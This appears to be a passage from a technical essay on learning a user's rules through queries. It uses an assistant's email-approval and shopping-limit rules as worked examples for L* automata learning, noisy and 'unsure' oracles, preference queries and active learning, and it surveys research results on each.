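
### Histories and states

A *finite automaton* is a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which an automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every state and letter. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state.

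The user's rule about email needs three states.

| State | After "approve" | After "send" | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval waiting (start) | Approval waiting | Broken | yes |
| Approval waiting | Approval waiting | No approval waiting | yes |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | no |

A state records what still matters about the past. Two histories lead to the same state when every continuation either keeps the rule after both or breaks it after both. The empty history and "as" are such a pair. The empty history and "a" are not, because a send is allowed after "a" but forbidden at the start. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can represent a rule exactly when this test sorts all histories into finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

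A small change to the rule can make the number of groups infinite. Suppose approvals add up, so that two in a row cover two sends. The continuation "ss" then separates "a" from "aa", "sss" separates "aa" from "aaa", and so on. No finite automaton fits this rule, so L* would keep proposing larger automata as long as the user kept finding counterexamples.

### The approval rule, step by step

L* stores the answers it receives in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a history and each column for a continuation, and each cell records whether the rule allows that history followed by that continuation. The learner uses some rows, called *candidates*, to represent states. The other rows, called *next steps*, each extend a candidate by one letter.

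At first the only candidate is the empty history and the only column is the empty continuation. The assistant asks about the empty string (yes), "a" (yes) and "s" (no).

L* then checks whether the table is *closed*, meaning that every next-step row matches the row of some candidate. If one doesn't, the learner has no state for that step to lead to. Here the row for "s" is "no" and the only candidate's row is "yes", so L* makes "s" a candidate too. It then queries the two new next steps, "sa" and "ss". Both answers are "no", which matches the row for "s", so the table is now closed.

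Each distinct candidate row becomes a state of the first hypothesis, and the next-step rows show where each letter leads. This gives an accepting state and a rejecting state. In the accepting state, "approve" changes nothing and "send" leads to the rejecting state, which no letter leaves. The assistant therefore proposes the rule "never send anything", which fits all five answers so far.

The user answers this first equivalence query with the counterexample "as", which is fine but which the proposed rule rejects. L* makes the counterexample and all its beginnings candidates, which adds "a" and "as". It then asks about the new next steps "aa" (yes), "asa" (yes) and "ass" (no).

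Now the table fails a second check, *consistency*, which requires any two candidates with the same row to still have matching rows after the same letter is added to both. The empty history and "a" both have the row "yes", so L* has been treating them as one state. But adding a send gives "s", which the user forbids, and "as", which the user allows. They must therefore be different states, so L* adds "s", the continuation that separated them, as a new column. The assistant needs five more answers to fill it, about "aas", "sas", "sss", "asas" and "asss".

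| Kind of row | History | Nothing more | Then "s" | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | (empty) | yes | no | No approval waiting |
| Candidate | a | yes | yes | Approval waiting |
| Candidate | s | no | no | Broken |
| Candidate | as | yes | no | No approval waiting |
| Next step | aa | yes | yes | Approval waiting |
| Next step | sa | no | no | Broken |
| Next step | ss | no | no | Broken |
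| Next step | asa | yes | yes | Approval waiting |
| Next step | ass | no | no | Broken |

This table is closed and consistent, and its candidates have three different rows, so the second hypothesis has three states. The user accepts it. The assistant has used two equivalence queries and 14 distinct labelled strings. (The table has 18 cells, but four of the strings appear in it twice.)

A user would find some of these questions odd, because five of the 14 strings ("sa", "ss", "sas", "sss" and "asss") continue after the assistant has already broken the rule. To ask about "sss", the assistant would have to say something like, "Suppose I sent a message without your approval, then a second, then a third. Would that be all right?"

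The user might also misunderstand the assistant's question. Asked about "sas", one user says no because the first send broke the rule. Another considers only the last send and says yes because it had approval. The two users agree about every history up to its first violation, but the assistant learns different automata from their answers. If the assistant accidentally sends a message without approval, the first user's automaton stays in "Broken" permanently, while the second user's recovers after a new approval.

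### How many queries L* needs

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the rule. Every wrong hypothesis has fewer than n states, and every counterexample adds at least one new kind of row to the table. L* therefore makes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses and needs at most n equivalence queries.

The membership queries are bounded by the size of the table. Besides the empty history, L* adds at most n − 1 candidates to close the table and at most m for each of up to n − 1 counterexamples. Each candidate has k next steps, and the table never has more than n columns. The number of cells is therefore at most

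(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n,

which grows in proportion to kmn². For the approval rule, with n = 3, k = 2 and m = 2, the bound is 63.

Without equivalence queries there is no such bound. Suppose a combination lock opens only for one sequence of ten binary digits. Its automaton has 12 states: eleven to count the correct digits entered, from zero to ten, and one for failure. But a learner that can only try sequences needs 1,023 membership queries in the worst case to find the right one among 1,024, even if it knows that exactly one opens the lock. Each extra digit adds one state and doubles the number of possible sequences.

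With equivalence queries, L* first proposes that the lock never opens, and the only possible counterexample is the combination itself. Its second proposal has eleven states and returns to the starting state after a wrong digit. After one more counterexample, its third proposal is correct. If that counterexample is as short as possible, the final table has 45 rows and at most 11 columns, so the learner needs fewer than 500 membership queries. For a lock with twenty digits, the same calculation gives fewer than 1,800, compared with more than a million without equivalence queries.

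The reduction in queries depends on an oracle that knows the combination. A learner that replaced the equivalence query with random checks would probably never open the lock.

### Cheaper ways to the same automaton

L* adds every beginning of a counterexample to its table, although only one point in the counterexample may matter. Rivest and Schapire showed how to find that point by binary search, using about log₂ m membership queries for a counterexample of length m. As Stan and colleagues explain, the learner replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the candidate that the hypothesis puts in the same state, and looks for the point where this changes the answer.

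In the email example, the first hypothesis puts "a" in the same state as the empty history. Replacing "a" with nothing turns the counterexample "as" into "s", and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The continuation "s" therefore separates the two histories, so the learner immediately adds it as a column. It finishes after 11 distinct strings instead of 14. Because this method never keeps two candidates with the same row, it doesn't need the consistency check either.

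Kearns and Vazirani replaced the table with a *discrimination tree*, which works like a flow chart. For the approval rule, the learner first asks whether a history is acceptable as it stands. If the answer is "no", the history belongs to the "Broken" state and the learner stops. It asks about a further send only if the answer is "yes". It never needs to ask about "sas" or "sss", which the table includes only because every row must have an entry in every column.

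A more recent algorithm, L#, stores strings in a tree and treats two histories as different states once some continuation has separated them. It then chooses questions that will separate the histories it cannot yet tell apart. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) gives its number of queries as proportional to kn² + n log m. With 50 states (n), 10 letters (k) and a counterexample of 1,000 letters (m), that is about 25,500, leaving out constant factors, compared with 25 million for kmn².

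Kruger and colleagues also deal with the odd questions about what follows a violation. In many systems an error is permanent. For example, after a network connection closes, every later message fails. If the learner knows this, it can stop extending a string once it produces an error. In the worked example, this would spare the user all five odd questions about the approval rule.

The largest system in their tests, a component of a lithography machine for making computer chips, had 115 states. With at most a million input symbols, ordinary L# found 27 of the states, and the version that stops at errors found 73. A third version, which also had a complete description of the sequences that lead to errors, learned the whole system with 8,368 symbols on average.

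Such a description has to be correct, though. In tests on a network security protocol, Kruger and colleagues altered four transitions in the description. A version of the algorithm that relied on the description to rule out sequences then returned a wrong automaton in 55.6 per cent of its runs.

In *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, Fica and Otop (2025) let the learner's designer state which strings are equivalent before any questions are asked. The designer could declare that "aa" always means the same as "a", because a second approval in a row changes nothing. The assistant could then work out the answers for "aa" and "aas" from those for "a" and "as". It could also reject, without showing the user, any hypothesis that treats "aa" and "a" differently. But if a user's approvals do add up, the advice is false, and the assistant could never learn the true rule while relying on it.

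These improvements mostly reduce the number of membership queries, which may not account for most of the testing. In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared L*, L# and two discrimination-tree algorithms on models of real systems, with random errors in the answers. On average, 66.3 per cent of the tests were used to search for counterexamples, and no algorithm was consistently the best.

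### What a wrong answer does

All these query bounds assume correct answers. Suppose the user is in a hurry and mistakenly says "no" to "aas". In the final table, the row for "aa" is then "yes, no", the same as the row for the empty history. The table is still closed and consistent, so the assistant proposes a rule in which a second approval cancels the first.

If the user objects that "aas" is fine, this contradicts an answer already in the table, and L* has no procedure for resolving the conflict. If the user objects with "aaaas" instead, the assistant has no contradiction to notice. The steps "as" are now forbidden after one approval but allowed after three, so L* concludes that one approval and three approvals must lead to different states, and it adds states to accommodate a mistake.

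In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much such mistakes affect the learned automaton. They generated fifty random automata with about 20 to 60 states and flipped a small share of the answers. The learner was a version of the algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani, with random checks in place of equivalence queries and a limit of 250 rounds. They then estimated how often the learned automaton misclassified random strings averaging 99 letters.

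| Answers flipped | Strings the learned automaton got wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

At the highest noise level, the learned automaton was wrong more than twelve times as often as the answers it had learned from, but at the lowest it was wrong far less often than they were. The two error rates are equal when somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25 per cent of the answers are wrong.

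Those errors were random, but Ye and colleagues also tested systematic ones. They gave each letter a fixed number, and the oracle wrongly accepted any string whose numbers added up to zero or less. However rare these errors were, the learned automaton was on average further from the truth than the oracle's own answers. The learner seems to have picked up part of the pattern in the errors. A user who always misjudges the same kind of history could mislead L* in this way, even if such histories seldom come up.

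The usual protection against random errors is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Ferreira and colleagues propose storing the answers outside the learner instead. When a new answer contradicts an old one, their system keeps the new one, discards the stored answers that conflict with it and restarts the learner. The learner then reuses the remaining answers rather than repeating those tests. On 36 models of real systems, such as network protocols, their system recovered the correct automaton in 95.5 per cent of runs, compared with 79.5 per cent for majority voting alone. It also tended to succeed with fewer repetitions.

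Both methods need errors that can change when the learner repeats a question. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, each string had one fixed answer, right or wrong, so repeating a question would not have helped. People probably make both kinds of error. Someone who tapped the wrong button may correct the mistake the second time, but someone who misread the rule will misread it again. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the learner asked each question five to thirty times, which few users would put up with.

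### Blanks in the table

An oracle may also have no answer. Stan and colleagues study problems that have more than one correct solution. For example, a learner may have to find an automaton that accepts every string in one set and rejects every string in another, but can either accept or reject any other string. If the learner asks about one of these other strings, the oracle replies "don't know".

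Their algorithm leaves those cells blank. It then uses a SAT solver to fill them in so that the table describes a valid automaton. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. If no way of filling in the cells works, the learner uses the conflict between the conditions to work out which candidates to add. The oracle can also give partial information, such as "if the first string is acceptable, so is the second", which the solver treats as another condition.

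Blanks make counterexamples harder to use. The binary search of Rivest and Schapire needs an answer at every point it tests, so with blanks the learner may have to examine the whole counterexample, testing a number of points proportional to m instead of log m. Still, on a set of problems of this kind, the algorithm solved 98 per cent within ten minutes, taking 6 seconds on average. An earlier tool solved 96 per cent and took 24 seconds.

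This approach would suit a user who doesn't care whether the automaton accepts "sss", because it takes "don't know" to mean that either answer will do. But a user who says "I don't know" because they are torn about a case has not given the assistant permission to choose whichever answer fits its table.

### A language model that may say "unsure"

A person could also describe a task in words and have a language model answer the learner's questions. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, tried this with a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot had to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, visiting a drying tile first if it got wet. The oracle was Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, which had to reason in writing and then finish with "yes", "no" or, in some runs, "unsure". When the researchers asked the model to write out the whole automaton,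 the result bore little relation to the task.

The learner also received two demonstrations of the task. In one kind of episode, the wind blows the robot into water and it goes to dry off before it recharges. The direct route would have been shorter, so the detour makes sense only if the direct route breaks a rule. The system therefore guesses that "water, then recharge" is forbidden and adds this to its labelled examples. It scores each candidate automaton D against a demonstration ξ by

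U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | π_D) + λ · size(D),

where π_D is the behaviour of a robot that is trying to satisfy D, and λ sets how heavily size counts. A low score means that the automaton is small and makes the demonstration unsurprising.

When the learner could not question the language model, its best automaton never scored as well as the true one within the allowed number of rounds. The learner tended to do better when it could ask more questions, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. Even when the language model's instructions contained all three rules, the learner still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton.

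Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the questions. The first found two small automata that fitted all the labels so far and asked about a string that one accepted and the other rejected. If the model was unsure, the learner ignored the reply and chose another query. The second was L*, which needs an entry in every cell of its table, so the researchers recorded "unsure" as "no".

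Letting the language model answer "unsure" helped both methods, especially L*. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer. The first method still did at least as well as L* throughout. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that this is because L* asks many questions to work out where each letter leads, even when all plausible automata give the same answer. The learner gains little from each such question, and the model gets another chance to make up an answer.

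L* uses each "no" as evidence about the whole rule, so recording "unsure" as "no" can teach an assistant that needs permission the wrong rule, even though it may seem cautious. If the oracle were unsure about "aas" and the assistant recorded "no", it would wrongly conclude that a second approval cancels the first, as it did with the hurried user.

The study covers only one task and one language model, and the model is weak by 2026 standards. It reports its results as curves without giving success rates, so it shows the direction of these effects better than their size.

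### Asking which of two histories is better

A user who finds it hard to say whether a history is acceptable may still be able to say which of two is better. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, cite earlier research that people are relatively bad at answering membership queries and make fewer mistakes when they compare two options. Their learning algorithm can use both kinds of query.

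To learn from a comparison, the learner assumes that the user never prefers a forbidden case to an allowed one. If the user prefers y to x, the learner can discard every rule that allows x but forbids y. If the user likes them equally, the rule must allow both or forbid both. If the user can't compare them, the learner learns nothing. For example, if the user says that "as" is better than "s", the assistant can discard any rule that allows unapproved sends but forbids approved ones.

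Comparisons alone can't identify the rule. The rules "everything is allowed" and "nothing is allowed" both fit any set of preferences, so the learner needs at least one membership query to tell them apart. But if the learner knows the user's ranking of all the cases, the concept is everything above some point on the list, and binary search will find that point with a few membership queries.

The designer assigns a weight to each kind of question, and the learner tries to keep the total weight of its questions low. Before each step, it picks one promising membership query and one promising comparison, and estimates how many of the remaining rules each would eliminate in the worst case. It also considers how useful each kind of question has been so far, since some users will find most pairs impossible to compare. In tests that included the robot's drying rule, Shah and colleagues found that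 extra comparisons could replace many membership queries.

The assumption behind this method is plausible for approved and unapproved emails, but less so for shopping. A user who has told the assistant not to buy crisps may still prefer crisps to lentils. The assistant would conclude from that preference that if it may buy lentils, it may also buy crisps.

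## Choosing real cases near the decision boundary: active learning

A learner that makes up its own cases, as L* does, can end up asking about unrealistic ones, such as three unapproved emails in a row. It can avoid this by asking only about cases that really occur. A household's shopping account might hold hundreds of past orders and saved items. The assistant can read them all without bothering anyone, and it needs the user's time only to answer its questions.

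In a 2009 survey of the field, Settles calls the most common arrangement *pool-based active learning*. The learner starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of real, unlabelled ones. It scores every case in the pool, asks about the one with the highest score, retrains on the answer and repeats. In the stream-based version, which Cohn and colleagues used, the learner receives cases one at a time and decides immediately whether to ask about each. A *synthesised query* is a question about a case the learner has constructed.

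Real cases also show the learner which cases are common. Freund, Seung and colleagues give an example in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* that amounts to a user with one spending limit for groceries and another for gifts. A question about groceries in the middle of the remaining range of possible limits halves the version space, and so does the next one. An assistant that asks only about groceries gains the maximum information from every question, but it learns nothing about gifts, and its error rate on future orders stops falling. If it picked its questions from the stream of real orders, gifts would keep turning up, and the rules that still fit the user's answers would keep disagreeing about them.

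### Three ways to pick a case

Suppose the assistant goes back to its 36 rules and the user refuses a $64 order for a repeat item from the usual shop. This eliminates every rule with a limit of $70 or more and leaves twenty: five limits, from $20 to $60, each with four combinations of requirements. The assistant has also trained a single statistical model on the same four answers. The model estimates the probability that the user would allow a purchase as

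P(allowed) = 1 / (1 + e^((price − 41)/10)).

It uses only the price because all four answers were about repeat items from familiar sellers, which provided no evidence for weighting anything else. The pool contains six items.

| Item | Price | Repeat item? | Familiar seller? | Model's P(allowed) | Rules that allow it (of 20) | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | $5 | no | yes | 0.97 | 10 | 1.00 |
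| Cigarettes | $9 | yes | yes | 0.96 | 20 | 0 |
| Phone case | $15 | no | no | 0.93 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Coffee, bulk pack | $38 | yes | yes | 0.57 | 12 | 0.97 |
| Lamp | $41 | no | no | 0.50 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Printer ink | $85 | yes | yes | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

*Uncertainty sampling* asks about the case on which a single model is least sure. With two labels, that is the case x for which

|P(allowed | x) − ½|

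is smallest, so the assistant would ask about the lamp. With more labels, the learner can pick the case with the highest entropy, −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), where the sum runs over the possible labels y.

*Query by committee* uses several models or rules that all fit the answers so far. They vote on each case, and the learner asks about the one that divides them most. A common measure is the vote entropy,

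−Σ (V(y)/C) log (V(y)/C),

where C is the size of the committee and V(y) is the number of votes for label y. If all twenty rules vote, the assistant asks about the tea. Large hypothesis classes make a full vote impractical, but Settles reports that committees of two or three have worked well.

The selective sampling of Cohn and colleagues asks about any case in the region of uncertainty, that is, any x for which two surviving rules h₁ and h₂ give

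h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x).

Four of the six items qualify, and this method doesn't rank them. Freund and colleagues analyse a committee method that ranks them indirectly. For each case, the learner draws two surviving rules at random and asks about the case only when they disagree. If a fraction χ of the rules allow the case, the two disagree with probability 2χ(1 − χ), which is 0.5 for the tea and 0.18 for the lamp.

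Asking about the lamp could eliminate eighteen of the twenty rules, but only if the answer is "yes", which just two of them predict. A "no" would eliminate only those two. Asking about the tea would eliminate ten rules whatever the answer. None of the three methods would choose the cigarettes, the item the user is most likely to hesitate over.

### The saving for a single limit

Suppose that only the price matters, and the assistant wants a limit that misjudges at most a share ε of future orders. It could ask the user to label m random orders and set its limit at the highest price the user approved. This limit is too inaccurate only if none of the m orders fell just below the true limit, in the stretch that contains a share ε of all orders. The chance of this is (1 − ε)^m, so by the same calculation as for random checks of a proposed rule, keeping it below δ takes about

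m = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

labels. With ε at 1 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, that is 300.

An active learner can take the same 300 orders without labels and sort them by price. The true limit lies in one of the 301 gaps between or beyond these prices, and binary search finds it in at most nine questions. The answers imply the labels of all the other orders, so the learner finds the same limit as if the user had labelled all 300. For a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, random sampling would need 2,996 labels, while binary search would need at most twelve. The number of labels grows in proportion to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, although the number of unlabelled orders the learner has to read still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

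Freund and colleagues prove a similar saving for a much wider range of rules, using the committee of two. If the learner saw the label of every case in the stream, the total information would grow only with the logarithm of the number of cases, because later labels are easier to predict. Each question the committee asks provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of information, about 0.84 bits when the rule consists of price limits. The questions can't provide more information than all the labels together, so the gaps between questions must grow exponentially. Long gaps mean that two randomly chosen surviving rules rarely disagree, so either one is rarely wrong. The proof assumes that the true rule is in the hypothesis class and that every answer is correct.

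### A narrow band that the learner must first find

The saving can disappear even when every answer is correct. Suppose the user wants a wine for dinner that is neither too cheap nor too expensive, and the acceptable prices cover 1 per cent of the bottles on sale. The assistant sorts the bottles by price and divides them into 100 equal groups. The acceptable price band could be any one of these groups, so each "no" eliminates only one possibility, as with the birthday present. In the worst case the assistant hears "no" 99 times. It then needs about 1/ε labels, the same order as random labelling. Once the assistant finds an acceptable bottle, two binary searches locate the edges of the band.

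If the band covered 20 per cent of the bottles, five evenly spaced questions would be enough to find it. The two cases could have the same hypothesis class and differ only in the true rule. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, therefore measures the number of labels needed using a quantity that depends on the target rule as well as the distribution of cases and the desired accuracy. The user can also make the search unnecessary by mentioning a bottle they enjoyed last time.

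As with the birthday present, a low error rate isn't enough, because an assistant that rejected every bottle would be right 99 per cent of the time.

The *disagreement coefficient* measures how prone a problem is to long searches like the one for the wine. It is defined as

θ = sup over r > 0 of Pr[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r.

Here h* is the best rule in the class, and B(h*, r) is the set of rules that differ from it on at most a share r of cases. DIS is the set of cases on which at least two of those rules disagree. The coefficient compares the size of DIS with r, the furthest any of those rules can be from h*.

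For a single spending limit, θ is 2. If a limit differs from the true one on at most 3 per cent of orders, those orders lie in the 3 per cent just below the true limit or the 3 per cent just above it. Nearly correct limits therefore disagree only near the boundary. For the narrow wine band, θ is about 100. A tiny band anywhere else in the price range differs from the true band on little more than 1 per cent of bottles, and every bottle can fall in some such tiny band. Even rules that are right about nearly 99 per cent of bottles can therefore disagree about any bottle in the shop, so the learner cannot concentrate its questions in a small region. For the band that covers 20 per cent of bottles, θ is 5.

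### When no rule fits every answer

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, removed the assumption that some rule fits every answer. Their algorithm, A² (short for "agnostic active"), also asks about cases in the region where the remaining rules disagree, but it doesn't discard a rule because of a single contradiction. It works as follows:

1. It draws random cases from the region and asks for their labels.
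2. It uses the answers to calculate a lower and an upper bound on each rule's error rate in that region.
3. It discards a rule only if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound of any rule.
4. When the region has shrunk by half, it starts again with a fresh sample from the smaller region.

This avoids the trap that led the assistant to a $171 limit for the user with separate limits for groceries and gifts. That search compared rules on ten purchases of its own choosing, and a rule that does well on chosen cases may do badly on ordinary ones. A² can compare rules fairly because a rule's error rate splits into two parts. If R is the region of disagreement, then

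error(h) = error inside R × Pr(R) + error outside R × (1 − Pr(R)).

The remaining rules all agree outside R, so they make the same errors there. A random sample from inside R is therefore enough to rank them by overall error. Because the sample has to be random, A² can't simply pick the case on which the rules are most evenly divided.

If A² stops, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a rule with an error rate of at most η + ε, where η is the error rate of the best rule in the class. Balcan and colleagues show that it does stop with reasonable methods for calculating the bounds, and that it never needs many more labels than a passive learner that uses the same bounds. According to Hanneke, the disagreement coefficient characterises how quickly A² converges in the worst case, and a later algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni depends less on this coefficient.

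How much A² saves depends on η. For spending limits, the number of labels grows roughly with log(1/ε) if η is below ε/16. If η is greater than ε, it grows roughly with

η² / ε²,

and no active learner can do fundamentally better. Suppose the best single limit misjudges 10 per cent of orders. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a tolerance of 1 per cent then takes 100 labels and a tolerance of 0.1 per cent takes 10,000. With perfect answers and a true limit, the same improvement cost three extra questions.

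Balcan and colleagues also warn that most active learning strategies are "noise seeking". As the learner nears the boundary, it often queries the cases with the least reliable labels, so an oracle that is right about nearly all ordinary cases may be wrong much more often about these.

An additive tolerance can also be too loose when the best rule is very accurate. If the best rule misclassifies 0.1 per cent of cases, A² with a tolerance of 1 per cent may return a rule that misclassifies 1.1 per cent, eleven times as many. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an algorithm for pools of discrete data whose error is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times that of the best rule. With ε at 0.1, the limit in this example would be 0.11 per cent.

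### A model's doubt and the true boundary

With the wine-free pool of six items, the model gave a 97 per cent probability that the user would allow the tea, although half the surviving rules forbade it. The neural network that missed one part of its concept had the same weakness. Cohn and colleagues explain that standard neural network training makes this worse, because it tends to produce sharp boundaries and confident outputs even where there is no training data.

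They solved this by training two networks on the same labels. They pushed one to label as few other cases positive as possible and the other to label as many positive as possible, then asked for new labels only where the two disagreed. They tested this on a power grid, where the label was whether a given set of loads was safe. Training on 500 random cases and 2,000 selected ones gave an error rate of 4.21 per cent, compared with 4.82 per cent for 2,500 random cases. They note that for a complex class, the region of disagreement may cover almost everything until the learner already knows the concept well.

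A language model working only from a prompt may not have learned from any of this user's answers. If the prompt says "buy ordinary household things", the model's probability for a lamp reflects how it interprets those words. That probability may be close to one half because the wording is vague, even if the user has no doubts about lamps. The model may also be sure about the cigarettes, when asking about them would test the user's boundary. Rewording the prompt can move the model's boundary without changing the user's.

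The variation among ten replies from one model to the same prompt may not cover the rules that fit the user's answers, so the replies don't form a committee of the kind described above. Fine-tuning the model on those answers should bring its boundary closer to the user's, but its confidence would still be only an estimate of where the user's boundary lies.

### How much selection saves in practice

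Settles gives a typical successful case, in which a classifier sorted 2,000 online posts into those about baseball and those about hockey. After 30 labels, it classified 81 per cent of posts correctly with uncertainty sampling and 73 per cent with random selection.

Such gains aren't reliable. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) list studies in which active learning failed to beat random selection, and conclude that no selection method is consistently the best. In one of these studies, Karamcheti and colleagues tried eight methods on questions about images, and none beat random selection. The methods tended to pick clusters of outliers, which taught the model little. Snijders and colleagues found a similar problem when models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After they removed the hardest examples from the pool, uncertainty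 sampling matched and even outperformed random selection. Lowell and colleagues found that the gains varied between models and tasks, and that examples selected for one model could be poor training data for another.

Most of these experiments were simulations in which researchers hid the labels in an already labelled dataset and revealed each one when the learner selected that case. Margatina and Aletras note that this treats every case as equally quick to label, although cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. They still suspect that simulations may understate what active learning can do with real data. The results could mislead in either direction, partly because researchers rarely tune the model separately for each method, as someone with a single real task probably would.

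In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) report a much larger reduction in labelled data, using human experts. They trained language models at Google to recognise ads that break the company's policies, such as clickbait. A prompted language model first labelled a large set of ads. The system then clustered the ads labelled "clickbait" separately from those labelled "benign" and looked for overlaps between the two sets of clusters. In each overlap, it found pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sent them to the experts. If there were too many pairs, it prioritised those that covered more of the range of ads.

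Krause and Chang used some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The fine-tuned model then labelled the ads again, and the process repeated until the model stopped improving, after five or six rounds. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, of which about 95 per cent were "benign".

They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Percentage agreement would be misleading here because two people who each marked a random 5 per cent of ads as clickbait would agree about 90 per cent of the time, even though their kappa would be zero.

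| Model size | Task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The selected sets contained roughly 250 to 450 training examples. The smaller model did about as well with these as with 100,000 crowd labels, and the larger model did clearly better. Neither came close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say that larger models in production have needed up to 10,000 times less data, but they give no detailed results for those models.

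The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing cases near the boundary, because the experts' labels were also better. On the selected ads, the crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. To separate the two effects, Krause and Chang would have needed a third group of models trained on expert labels for randomly chosen ads. The test ads also came from the selection process, so the scores may not reflect performance on ordinary ads. The experts had to label these test ads too, for a total of about 650 expert-labeled ads on the easier task and 400 on the harder one.

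Selection probably did help in one respect, by supplying more clickbait ads. Fewer than 1 per cent of the ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so 400 random ads would contain fewer than four on average, but about 40 per cent of the selected ads were clickbait. The prompted model had in effect found the narrow band before the experts started work, even though it missed many clickbait ads.

Krause and Chang report that their method reliably beats crowd labels only when agreement among the experts is above about 0.8. The experts could therefore still consistently classify most of the ads that confused the model. If those ads had also confused the experts, a few hundred expert labels could hardly have replaced 100,000 others.

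## Questions a person cannot meaningfully answer

Google's experts could classify most of the ads that confused the model, partly because they were all real ads. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum described a learner that constructed its own cases for people to judge. It did worse than a crude guess made without asking any questions, and many researchers concluded that membership queries had no practical use.

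### From a program to a person

Baum designed the learner to train neural networks. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), the algorithm could query the correct output for any input, and Baum expected that a human expert could supply the answer for most problems of interest.

Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* describes a method for learning a network whose hidden units each test which side of a flat boundary an input lies on. The learner starts with one positive and one negative example. Because the network gives them different outputs, at least one boundary must cross the straight line between them. The learner finds a crossing by binary search, first asking about the midpoint, and then looks nearby for more points on the same boundary. Once it has as many points as the inputs have dimensions, it can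 solve for the boundary's position and tilt.

In Baum and Lang's tests, the oracle was a program. On random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, the learner found at least 197 of the hidden units in each of five trials, and the networks it built classified at least 98 per cent of new cases correctly. On a smaller problem with 30 hidden units, it reached 99 per cent in an hour and a half, while backpropagation, the standard training method, had fitted only 90 per cent of its training data after 150 hours.

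Another target was parity, which here means whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The midpoint of two such strings has a 0.5 wherever they differ, and parity has no meaning for a 0.5. Baum and Lang therefore extended the definition to all real numbers by taking the output of a particular network as the right answer. The learner reached 99.7 per cent accuracy, but its oracle could label the in-between cases only because the researchers had decided in advance how to label them.

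Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe Lang and Baum's attempt to have an algorithm learn handwritten digits by asking people about borderline cases. The algorithm would ask about a blur halfway between a "5" and a "7", and people's answers were very inconsistent. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, add that many of the images contained no recognisable character.

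Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, quotes the original report, which describes a slightly different task. Lang and Baum expected people to make mistakes if they had to type a label for one flashed image after another, so they let people move through the images with a mouse and click on the one that seemed to lie right at the edge of recognisability. Strictly speaking, people were pointing to the boundary rather than answering membership queries.

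The learner had to separate two digits with a single flat boundary. Three ordinary training methods, which received extra labelled digits instead of clicks, did better. So did a baseline that placed the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse. Lang and Baum suggested that the question was beyond human competence.

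Bary objects that finding the edge between two digits is unintuitive, that other kinds of query would suit people better, and that the learner received no additional real digits. The lack of additional digits explains why the learner did worse than the three training methods, but not why it did worse than the halfway boundary, which used the same two images and no human help. A likely reason is that errors in the clicks tilted the learner's boundary. If two points on a line are ten units apart and each is off by half a unit, in opposite directions, the line tilts by about 6 degrees. If they are only one unit apart, it tilts by 45 degrees.

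The experiment is therefore weak evidence about yes/no questions. But a yes/no version would have shown people the same images.

### Why the halfway case is often not a case

The binary search for a spending limit did not have this problem because the midpoint of two prices is another price. The midpoint of two images is their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks something like a double exposure, with the 5 and the 7 both at half strength. Real digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a straight line between two of them lies mostly outside that part.

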